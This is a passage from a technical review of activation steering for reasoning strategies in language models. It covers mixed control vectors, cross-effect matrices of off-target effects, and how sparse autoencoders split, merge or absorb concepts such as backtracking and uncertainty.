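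Random false positives shorten the vector without changing its direction, and a larger α makes up for that. Errors that favour uncertain passages change the direction. They can arise when the labeller mistakes doubt for backtracking (false positives) or misses corrections that the model makes without any sign of doubt (false negatives). Labelling more data in the same way would reproduce the error.

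Language models express doubt and changes of mind in similar words, so errors of this kind are likely. In an example from Venhoff and colleagues, a model is solving a riddle about something with cities but no houses (a map). GPT-4o labelled the sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" as backtracking. The sentence proposes a new interpretation but also expresses doubt, and its hidden states probably reflect both. Including them in the average for backtracking would then mix in doubt, even if the label is correct.

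Labelling by keywords makes the errors more systematic. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits reasoning into "thoughts" at each blank line. A thought counts as reflection if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure", and as a transition if it starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach". All other thoughts count as execution, meaning ordinary step-by-step work.

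Under these rules, "Earlier I multiplied 12 by £2, which is wrong, so back to counting packs" counts as execution because it contains none of the keywords. "Another way: £8 buys four packs, and four packs hold 12 pens" counts as a transition, although it verifies the answer.

Chen and colleagues wanted shorter reasoning, and misclassifying strategies in this way did little to prevent it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 4,526 tokens per response without steering. The average was 3,115 tokens with a vector based only on the opening words, 3,522 with one based only on the phrases, and about 3,150 with both.

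### Contrasts between long and short reasoning

Several of the best-known steering methods for reasoning aren't designed to isolate a strategy. Fang and colleagues say that three of them contrast short responses with long ones, and that the resulting vectors allow only coarse control, for instance of length. Of the three, this description best fits *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The other two, *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) and *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), use different contrasts, as does the method of Chen and colleagues.

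| Study | What they contrast | Where they read the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Long and ordinary reasoning on the same question | End of the reasoning |
| Lin and colleagues | Fast and slow reasoning on the same question | End of a short opening segment |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard and easy questions | Just before the reasoning begins |
| Chen and colleagues | Execution and all other thoughts | Blank lines between thoughts |

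The formula for the difference of means explains why a contrast in length can't select a strategy. Suppose backtracking has an average strength of 0.10 in long reasoning and 0.01 in short reasoning, verification has 0.15 and 0.03, and planning has 0.12 and 0.06. The vector then contains the backtracking, verification and planning directions with strengths of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.06. Changing α multiplies all three by the same number, so a researcher can't increase backtracking without also increasing verification and planning. This isn't a problem for controlling length, since all three strategies make the response longer.

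Tang and colleagues describe long reasoning as a bundle of planning, validation and backtracking. Working with ordinary models rather than reasoning models, they built a vector by averaging the difference between long and ordinary reasoning over a set of questions. Adding this vector at the first token made the models write longer and more detailed solutions. Their full method also adds a second vector with information about the subject. When they removed the long-reasoning vector from the full method, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems fell from 76.2 to 73.4 per cent. The vector was therefore useful, but it did not let them choose among the three strategies.

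Lin and colleagues matched their examples much more closely. They noticed that the shortest responses of a distilled model tended to begin with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright", so they forced the model to start with "To" to get a fast response to compare with a slow one. They kept only pairs in which both answers were correct, then cut the fast response after two steps and the slow one to about the same length. The question, correctness and length therefore roughly cancelled out.

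They then used principal component analysis instead of a simple average, after reversing the sign of half the differences. This analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If every difference equals one common vector plus noise that is equally strong in every direction, it recovers the direction of the common vector, which the average also estimates. It therefore does not separate concepts that consistently differ together.

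Steering along this direction changed the overall style of reasoning. As Lin and colleagues pushed the models towards slow thinking, the sample responses contained more validation and backtracking. Without steering, a 32-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 10,680 tokens and 69.2 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024. A push towards slow thinking raised these averages to 14,255 tokens and 73.8 per cent, while an equally strong push towards fast thinking lowered them to 8,000 tokens and 60.8 per cent.

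The opening segments were so short that they probably contained little backtracking. The vector may therefore represent a general mode of careful reasoning that later leads to backtracking and validation, rather than a sum of separate directions for the two. Better-matched pairs wouldn't solve that problem, because fast and slow thinking inherently differ in many strategies.

Sheng and colleagues took mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and recorded the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, before any reasoning had been written. They then subtracted the average hidden state at the easiest level from the average at each higher level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99, and were longer for harder problems.

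Steering with the average of the four vectors changed how many tokens the model used for reasoning but not the length of its final answer. The change came largely from the marker that ends the reasoning. Adding the vector lowered that marker's logit and subtracting it raised the logit, while randomly chosen tokens were affected far less. Sheng and colleagues also found some effect on the scores of words related to reasoning. Lowering the marker's logit makes the model reason for longer, but the vector doesn't determine whether it uses the extra tokens to plan, to verify or to repeat itself.

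Chen and colleagues came closest to separating strategies. They subtracted the average hidden state of reflection and transition thoughts from that of execution thoughts, and added the result at the breaks between thoughts. They pooled reflection and transition because they wanted to reduce both, and the two were closer to each other than to execution in a two-dimensional map of the hidden states. Across three models and several test sets, the method reduced token use by 11.8 to 50.4 per cent.

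Steering also improved accuracy, but the gain depended on how the model picked its tokens. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model always chose the most likely token, steering raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.0 to 78.0 per cent. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the unsteered model already scored 79.9 per cent, and steering added only 1.7 points. A model that always chooses the most likely token can easily get stuck in a loop. Chen and colleagues report that steering prevents endless rechecking, so much of the larger gain may come from preventing such loops.

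Chen and colleagues also weakened reflection and transition separately in a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 85.8 per cent to 88.6 per cent when they weakened reflection, 87.8 per cent when they weakened transition, and 89.4 per cent when they weakened both. The similar gains could come from two separate controls, or from two vectors that each suppress both kinds of thought. They report only accuracy for these tests, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

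## How far steering one behaviour moves others

Researchers can test whether a mixed control vector also changes several behaviours in the text a model writes. They steer one behaviour at a time, measure the others and record the results in a cross-effect matrix.

### The cross-effect matrix

The matrix has a row for each behaviour researchers steer and a column for each behaviour they measure. Entry (i, j) is the change in behaviour j when they increase the steering strength for behaviour i by one unit. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the others are off-target effects. Clean control means large entries on the diagonal and entries close to 0 everywhere else.

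In this invented matrix, each entry is the change in the number of times a strategy appears in a response.

| Steered strategy | Backtracking | Verification | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | +6 | +3 | −1 |
| Verification | +1 | +5 | 0 |
| Planning | −2 | 0 | +4 |

Steering towards backtracking adds six instances of backtracking to a response, but also three of verification. Steering towards verification adds only one instance of backtracking, so the matrix is not symmetric. Fang and colleagues' control effectiveness metric depends only on the diagonal, which contains each vector's effect on the behaviour it targets, and all three vectors would score well on this metric.

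A researcher who knows the whole matrix can correct for the off-target effects if the effects of different vectors are additive. Adding the backtracking vector at strength 1, subtracting the verification vector at strength 0.6 and adding the planning vector at strength 0.25 changes backtracking by 6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 4.9, verification by 3 − 3 = 0 and planning by −1 + 1 = 0. Off-target effects therefore don't rule out fine-grained control, but the correction works only for behaviours that someone has measured.

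### Measuring 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such a matrix for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and empathy. They used three ordinary language models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from prompts that encourage it and prompts that suppress it, and added the vector at one middle layer. The matrix has a column for every behaviour, but a row only for each vector that reliably changed its target behaviour in the intended direction. There were 52 such vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in the Qwen model.

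Ong and colleagues tested each vector on 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to messages from upset customers, because a behaviour such as empathy can only change when the prompt gives the model an occasion to show it. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses at each of five steering strengths. A separate, larger model then scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength, and they used the average slope across prompts as the matrix entry. One matrix took about 128,000 responses.

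Sampled text varies even without steering, so a slope is rarely exactly 0. Each matrix has more than 3,000 off-diagonal entries, and over 150 of them would pass an ordinary 5 per cent significance threshold by chance even if steering had no off-target effects. Ong and colleagues therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted entries to 5 per cent, and set the rest to zero. They also steered with random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength, which changed the scores by only about 0.007. When they computed the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the effects ranked similarly in both (correlations of 0.73 to 0.86).

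Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed an off-target effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. The largest was 1.09 points, when steering the smaller Gemma model towards explaining policies clearly also made it show more initiative. These effect sizes cover the full range of strengths, from subtracting the vector to adding it, so adding it alone would have roughly half the effect.

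A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. Most vectors make responses either fuller, with more initiative and deeper explanations, or terser. Response length explains at most 19 per cent of the measured effects. In text the models wrote without steering, the strongest pattern accounts for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance, so the behaviours don't normally rise and fall together to this degree. Mixed control vectors could explain the difference. If the prompts that encourage most behaviours also encourage a fuller answer, every vector computed from them will contain some elaboration. But this can't be the whole explanation, since about half the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

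The sizes of the effects are less certain than their existence, because a language model assigned all the scores. When one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, the two rankings reached the planned level of agreement for only four of them.

### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide

Measuring a whole matrix takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare the steering vectors instead and expect little spillover where the cosine similarity is low. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in off-target effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 per cent.

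The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, but their effects on each other's behaviours often differ. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent. For instance, steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

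Cosine similarity also does not account for how later layers transform the change. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, with confidence along (1, 0) and backtracking along (0, 1), so the cosine between the two directions is 0. A later layer subtracts half the confidence entry from the backtracking entry. Adding confidence at strength 3 first changes the state by (3, 0), which the later layer turns into (3, −1.5), so backtracking falls. Adding backtracking at strength 3 changes the state by (0, 3), which the later layer leaves unchanged. Confidence therefore affects backtracking but not the other way round, and orthogonalising the directions cannot remove this effect because they are already at right angles.

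The one-sided effect that Cheng and colleagues found between confidence and backtracking fits this pattern. The table shows how steering changed the probability of a backtracking word and the model's stated confidence. Each change is the difference between adding a vector and subtracting it. Cheng and colleagues measured stated confidence by having the model complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9, then averaging the digits weighted by their probabilities.

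| Model | Vector | Backtracking probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.72 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Backtracking | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Backtracking | 0.641 | 1.22 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.09 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Backtracking | 0.814 | 0.56 |

In two of the three models, the confidence vector had a slightly larger effect on backtracking than the backtracking vector did, although their cosine similarity averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122 in the ten layers around the one where confidence steering worked best. Cheng and colleagues chose the best training data and layer separately for each measurement, so a row of the table can combine two versions of a vector, and the table isn't quite a cross-effect matrix. This choice favours large effects, yet the backtracking vector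 changed stated confidence by little more than a point.

Two further results suggest that later layers turn a lack of confidence into backtracking. With the logit lens, the confidence vector of the Olmo model corresponds to words such as "flawless" and "questionable", while the backtracking vectors correspond to words such as "But" and "However". The confidence vector affects backtracking most when added in the middle layers, whereas the backtracking vector keeps its effect up to the final layers. The backtracking vector can work that late because it directly raises the score of "But", while a vector that represents doubt needs later layers to act on it.

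*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports something similar for vectors computed from a base model, before it was trained to reason. These vectors make the reasoning-trained model backtrack, although they don't point towards the unembedding columns of backtracking words. Vectors from later layers do, but they are less effective for steering.

Fang and colleagues' method can't have off-target effects of this kind, because they add their vectors after the last layer.

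Ong and colleagues tried to predict off-target effects by estimating what the later layers do. From ordinary, unsteered responses, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the hidden state a few layers further on from the hidden state at the steered layer. They also fitted a vector rⱼ for each behaviour j, which predicts the score for that behaviour from the later hidden state. The predicted effect of steering with vector vᵢ on behaviour j is then

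(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

In the two-entry example, W keeps both entries and subtracts half of the first from the second, so the formula gives the correct effect in both directions.

This method needed at most about 2,000 unsteered responses per model. Ong and colleagues tested it on vectors whose effects they had held back, using only behaviours that the rⱼ could recognise reliably. Its predicted ranking of off-target effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect method would have reached only 0.83 to 0.91. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be strongest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

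The size of an effect depends mostly on which behaviour researchers measure, since some behaviours react to almost any steering. A behaviour's average reaction to other vectors predicted the largest effects better than the forecast did. The forecast can help researchers decide what to check, but it is too inaccurate to replace measurement.

### Imperfect vectors and real dependencies

Steering can have off-target effects even when the vector captures only the intended concept. If low confidence normally makes a model reconsider its answer, even a perfect confidence vector should change how often the model backtracks. A better vector would eliminate effects that come from mixing concepts, but eliminating this one would require breaking a link in the model's own reasoning.

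Cheng and colleagues have some evidence that the link between confidence and backtracking is real. In unsteered text, the further a hidden state extended along the confidence vector, the less likely the model was to backtrack, with correlations of −0.46 to −0.68 in the three models. In the Olmo and Qwen models, this distance also correlated with whether the model stopped at its answer (0.49 and 0.64), but in the distilled model it did not. They caution that steering shows that the confidence vector can change backtracking, but not that unsteered models rely on it to the same extent.

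Relationships between concepts can produce off-target effects too. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) read short stories and rate how strongly each expressed six emotions. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, which makes sense, since sad stories are often angry and seldom happy. The closer two emotions were in a map of the model's ratings, the more steering towards one raised the rating for the other (correlation 0.65, compared with 0.42 for genres). Related meanings are not the only cause, though, since a third set of concepts, chosen arbitrarily, showed larger off-target effects and smaller intended ones than the emotions and genres.

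Methods that steer the same behaviour can have different off-target effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared five steering methods on safety-related behaviours in three models, using 18 datasets. In one test, they steered Llama 3.1 to make fewer claims that neither its training data nor the prompt supports. A vector from principal component analysis also made the model contradict the texts in its prompts less often, while one from a difference of means made it contradict them more often. This suggests that off-target effects come partly from the vector, and not only from dependencies within the model. However, the two methods also differed in where they added the vector: the first used all tokens, and the second only those after the instruction.

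Siu and colleagues call all off-target effects "entanglement" and compare them with the intended effect. They define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising a score from 60 to 80 per cent gives 0.5. Entanglement is the square root of the average squared change on all the datasets for other behaviours. If there are two such datasets and their scores change by +3 and −4 percentage points, entanglement is √((0.03² + 0.04²)/2), or about 0.035. With effectiveness at 0.5, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is about 14. Because the changes are squared, an accidental improvement counts as much as an accidental deterioration of the same size.

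The ratios that Siu and colleagues measured ranged from about −1, where steering made the target behaviour worse, to 9.7. No method was best for every target and model. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean useful control, because very weak steering can have few side effects by changing very little. One method for reducing bias had a ratio above 7 in two models, although none of the bias interventions achieved as much as 20 per cent of the possible improvement.

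Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which adds the vector only if the prompt's hidden state is similar enough to a reference vector. They compared it with steering with the layer and strength chosen purely for effectiveness, which often more than doubled entanglement relative to their standard setting. Conditional steering was about as effective or better for two of the three groups of target behaviours, with less entanglement. It did worse for bias because prompts about bias resemble ordinary ones, so the condition was met too often.

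Conditional steering would help less with reasoning strategies. It protects prompts that need no steering, but backtracking, verification and planning all occur in the same response. Adding a vector to steer one of them also steers any unwanted strategy that the vector encodes.

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause entanglement but stress that their experiments don't establish this. Their results are equally compatible with mixed control vectors and with real dependencies in the model.

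### More specific targets

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether steering gets harder as the target becomes more specific. Its benchmark, SteerEval, defines each target at three levels of specificity. For redundancy in language, the model should repeat itself more at level 1, restate a point in other words straight away at level 2, and include the characters "(i.e.," at level 3. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 4, for matching the target, following the user's instruction and fluency, and Xu and colleagues combined them. The table gives the combined scores of Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) on language features.

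| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| Difference of means | 2.98 | 2.78 | 0.14 |
| Trained control vector | 2.82 | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.72 | 3.03 | 3.21 |

The difference of means did well at levels 1 and 2, but at level 3 it did no better than no steering. The results for personality and sentiment targets followed the same pattern. The trained vector, which Xu and colleagues optimised on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, still worked at level 3, although it did considerably worse there in the two other models they tested. Adding a vector can therefore produce even very specific behaviour to some extent, but a difference of means often doesn't find the right vector.

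These results are weaker evidence about reasoning strategies than they appear. Backtracking and checking a result by another method are ways of proceeding rather than fixed strings of characters, so they resemble level 2 more than level 3. At level 2, the difference of means lost little or nothing in this model. But Xu and colleagues computed it from pairs of answers that differed in as few words as possible, and such pairs are hard to write for reasoning strategies. Their main comparison covers only language features, personality and sentiment, although they also built a separate set of reasoning patterns. Their scores measure instruction-following and fluency, but not whether steering towards one target also produced another.

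Cai and colleagues measured off-target effects on task performance. In one test, they steered three models towards shorter reasoning on MATH-500 and checked whether the answers were still correct.

| Model | Method | Change in length | Accuracy (without steering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Difference of means | −3.2% | 81.8% (80.6%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt | −41.5% | 77.0% (80.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Difference of means | −19.3% | 30.6% (50.6%) |
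| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | −29.6% | 47.2% (50.6%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Difference of means | −1.0% | 48.4% (48.4%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt | −38.4% | 43.8% (48.4%) |

Steering with the difference of means either barely changed the length of the reasoning or, in the Llama model, lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. A prompt shortened the reasoning far more in every model and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Cai and colleagues tested a feature from a sparse autoencoder only on Gemma, where steering with it shortened the reasoning by 1 per cent, as did the difference of means. These steering effects are much weaker than the changes in length that Cheng and colleagues achieved. One possible reason is that Cai and colleagues took both the long and the short examples from GPT-5.1, whereas Cheng and colleagues built their vectors from the models' own reasoning.

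Steering for better reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. The best method for each model raised accuracy on new MATH-500 problems by 0.7 to 3.2 points. With Qwen3-8B, one method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.0 to 26.7 per cent, or five more problems out of 30, but left it unchanged on AMC 2023, an easier competition. With the Llama model, the same method raised accuracy on AMC 2023 from 25 to 35 per cent and lowered it on AIME 2024 from 6.7 to 3.3 per cent.

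The vectors in this test almost certainly mixed better reasoning with other features of GPT-5.1's writing. Cai and colleagues contrasted GPT-5.1's correct solutions with the steered model's own attempts at the same problems, so the difference includes everything that sets GPT-5.1's writing apart.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a similar problem on arithmetic tasks. Steering towards correct reasoning changed the length of the responses, how often the model used a step called BACK, and whether its expressions could be parsed, but these changes showed no common pattern of better reasoning. Steering at more points in each response changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse.

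### The missing matrix for reasoning strategies

There appears to be no published matrix showing how steering each reasoning strategy in a full set affects the others. Venhoff and colleagues evaluated each of their vectors by how well it controlled the behaviour it was meant to steer. Most of those vectors had low cosine similarity to one another, but that doesn't establish how much steering one behaviour changes the others. Cheng and colleagues measured effects in both directions, but only between backtracking and confidence, and confidence is not a strategy.

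Of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours, the tendency to verify is the closest to one of Fang and colleagues' five strategies. Steering towards it worked in two of the three models. In the larger Gemma model, they found no usable range of strengths for that vector and left it out. However, none of the three is a reasoning model, and verifying in a short reply may differ from checking a result midway through a long chain of reasoning.

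For Fang and colleagues' five strategies, the matrix would have 25 entries. Their judges already compare steered and unsteered reasoning for the target strategy, which covers the five entries on the diagonal. Asking the judges about the other four strategies in the same texts would fill in the remaining 20 without any new steering.

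## How a sparse autoencoder separates a mixed activation

Fang and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, and use one of those directions as the control vector rather than deriving it by contrasting sets of examples. The training needs no labels, so labelling errors and badly matched comparison examples can't distort the directions. But concepts that often occur together can still end up in one direction, because the SAE separates concepts only by their pattern of occurrence.

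### Encoding and rebuilding a hidden state

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list z of strengths, one for each direction in the dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

z = σ(E(x − c) + t)

x̂ = Dz + c

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions. The rebuilt state x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector c. Each row of E detects one direction. The row's dot product with x − c, plus a constant from t, gives a raw score, and the activation function σ sets most scores to 0. A direction together with its strength is a feature.

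Training adjusts E, D, c and t to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. Reducing this error alone would not separate the concepts mixed in x, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can usually express the same hidden state in many ways. The SAE also has to use few features at a time, and there are two common ways to enforce this.

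One is an L1 penalty. Here σ is ReLU, so no strength is negative, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where λ sets the price of using features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe two side effects. The SAE could evade the penalty by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller, so designers fix the length of every direction at 1. The penalty also shrinks strengths that should be large. If a hidden state is exactly one direction at strength 1 and λ is 0.2, the cheapest strength is 0.9, because the saving on the penalty outweighs the small error.

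Fang and colleagues use the other method, which keeps the K largest scores and sets all others to 0. This TopK rule needs no penalty and doesn't shrink the strengths, but it gives every token the same number of features, however complex its hidden state. A variant called BatchTopK sets only the average number across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

In Fang and colleagues' SAE, K is 50 and the dictionary has 65,536 directions, so about one feature in 1,300 is active at any token. The matrices E and D have 268 million entries each, so the SAE is about a fifteenth the size of the 8-billion-parameter model whose hidden states it decomposes. Fang and colleagues trained the SAE on hidden states from a mixture of chatbot conversations and reasoning traces.

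### Why a sparse code can separate concepts

In the two-dimensional example, backtracking has the direction b = (0.8, 0.6), uncertainty u = (0, 1) and verification v = (0.8, −0.6). The hidden state (0.8, 0.6) could be b at strength 1, or v at strength 1 plus u at strength 1.2, since (0.8, −0.6) + (0, 1.2) = (0.8, 0.6). Both rebuild the state perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the first, which uses one feature at strength 1, than for the second, which uses two with a total strength of 2.2.

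An SAE has to find the right code with a single multiplication by E, without searching through possible codes. Suppose the rows of E are b, u and v, the constants are 0, and K is 1. The table shows the three scores for each of four hidden states, and the feature the TopK rule keeps.

| Concepts present | Hidden state | Score for b | Score for u | Score for v | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
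| Backtracking | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.28 | b at 1 |
| Uncertainty | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | u at 1 |
| Verification | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | −0.6 | 1 | v at 1 |
| Uncertainty and verification | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.4 | b at 0.88 |

When one concept is present at a time, the SAE identifies all three correctly, although the layer has only two neurons. The TopK rule removes the interference between the readouts.

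The rule does not prevent the mistake in the last row, where uncertainty and verification together still look like backtracking. The rebuilt state has a squared error of only 0.026, so the mistake would add little to the training loss. Allowing more features doesn't necessarily help. Under an L1 penalty, the lowest-penalty exact code for this state is 0.83b + 0.17v, which has a total strength of 1, while the true code, u + v, has a total strength of 2. Such confusions should be rarer in 4,096 dimensions.

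The example so far assumed that the dictionary already contained the right directions. Training can find them because the hidden states that contain only a given concept all lie along one line, whatever the concept's strength. If b, u and v each often occur alone, these states form three lines, and a dictionary with one direction along each line can rebuild every such state from one feature. A dictionary made of the two neuron axes would need two features for backtracking, with a total strength of 1.4. This is the basis for Fang and colleagues' statement that sparsity encourages each feature to capture a single concept.

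### How sparsity can merge concepts

The same preference for few features can also produce a mixture. Suppose the model is uncertain exactly when it backtracks, and always to the same degree. Every relevant hidden state is then a multiple of b + u. Two separate features, each at strength 1, would have an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature in the direction of b + u would have a penalty equal to the length of that sum, which is 1.79 in the two-dimensional example and 1.41 if b and u are orthogonal. Under the TopK rule, merging the two features frees a place for another concept. In both cases the SAE learns the mixture.

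Like the sparse autoencoder, a difference of means cannot separate concepts that always occur together. It gives both concepts equal weights, so it also yields a multiple of b + u.

Occurring apart some of the time is not enough either. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, the model backtracks in 100 and is uncertain in 70 of those, and it is also uncertain in 180 others. Let b and u be orthogonal and of length 1. With one feature for each concept, the strengths over all the passages add up to 350. If the dictionary has room for a third feature, in the direction of b + u, it can handle the 70 passages where both are present, and the total falls to 309. The SAE would then have these features:

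- backtracking alone, active in 30 passages
- uncertainty alone, active in 180 passages
- backtracking with uncertainty, active in 70 passages

A researcher looking for the feature most often active during backtracking would choose the merged one. Uncertainty accounts for half of its squared length, compared with a fifth for the difference of means computed from the same passages. An SAE can therefore produce a more mixed control vector than the method it is supposed to improve on. But its dictionary also contains b alone, which the difference of means did not yield, so the result depends on which feature the researcher picks.

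Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. Six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, can describe every combination with two active at a time, but nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. A large enough SAE may learn the nine even if colour and shape are independent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a different mechanism, which involves the words that accompany reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they prove for a simplified model that a sparse code tends to keep a recurring cue word and lose the more varied content around it.

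### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a general concept into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for those beginning with a small l. Backtracking might similarly split into one feature for correcting a calculation and another for returning to the problem statement. Both could be labelled "backtracking", but steering with the calculation feature would not help a model that had misread the question. Splitting is relatively harmless if the researcher notices it, and may even allow finer control.

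Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one concept implies another. Let n stand for noticing a mistake and b for going back to an earlier step, with both directions orthogonal and of length 1, and suppose the model never goes back without having noticed a mistake. Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE with an L1 penalty can then lower its cost by moving a share δ of n into the feature for going back:

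| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for noticing a mistake | n − δb | n |
| Feature for going back | b | b + δn |

If the model notices a mistake but doesn't go back, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the decoder returns n. If it notices and goes back, the hidden state is n + b and the strengths are 1 − δ and 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)n + b + δn, which is n + b. This reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1, but the sum of the two strengths is 2 − δ, so training pushes δ towards 1. In the proof, the second direction can grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so training still pushes δ towards 1.

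At δ = 1, the feature for noticing a mistake does not activate when the model goes back, even though the model has noticed a mistake every time. The decoder direction of the feature for going back now mixes both concepts. A control vector uses only the decoder direction, so one built from the first feature still represents only noticing a mistake, despite that feature's misleading activations. A vector built from the feature for going back would combine both concepts, even though that feature activates reliably.

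If "backtracking" is the specific concept, steering with its feature also adds the recognition of a mistake. That is probably welcome, since Fang and colleagues include this recognition in their definition. If "backtracking" is the general concept, more specific features may absorb it, leaving its own feature inactive in many passages where the model clearly backtracks. A researcher could then overlook that feature even though it is the best control vector.

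Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four orthogonal concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE showed the absorption that the proof predicts. Letting the specific concept occur on its own 5 per cent of the time reduced the mixing but did not remove it. When both concepts were present at strength 1, the general concept's feature had a strength of only 0.67, and the specific concept's feature had 1.05. These strengths imply that the specific feature's direction consisted of its own concept at about 0.95 and the general one at about 0.31.

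Chanin and colleagues found the same fault in language models, using a word's first letter as the concept because it is easy to check. In an SAE for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), one feature was active for most words beginning with S but inactive for "short", for which a more specific feature was active instead. The specific feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the small "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

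Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some that use TopK. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure doesn't work beyond layer 17 of that model's 26 layers, because by then attention has copied the first-letter information to another token. The results therefore don't show how common absorption is after the last layer, where Fang and colleagues add their vectors. No single SAE feature was as accurate as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled hidden states.

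### Different dictionaries for the same model

If SAEs recovered the concepts a model uses, a larger SAE should find the same concepts as a smaller one, adding only those the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight GPT-2 Small SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant the feature added information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise meant it duplicated information already represented there.

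A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 that lacked a close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of them responded to "make sure", a phrase that Chen and colleagues use to recognise reflection. The smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing text where this feature was active. An SAE can therefore lack a feature for a strategy because its dictionary is too small.

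Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because their features often combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE, treating each direction as a hidden state. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used an average of four to represent each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of their content didn't break down in this way.

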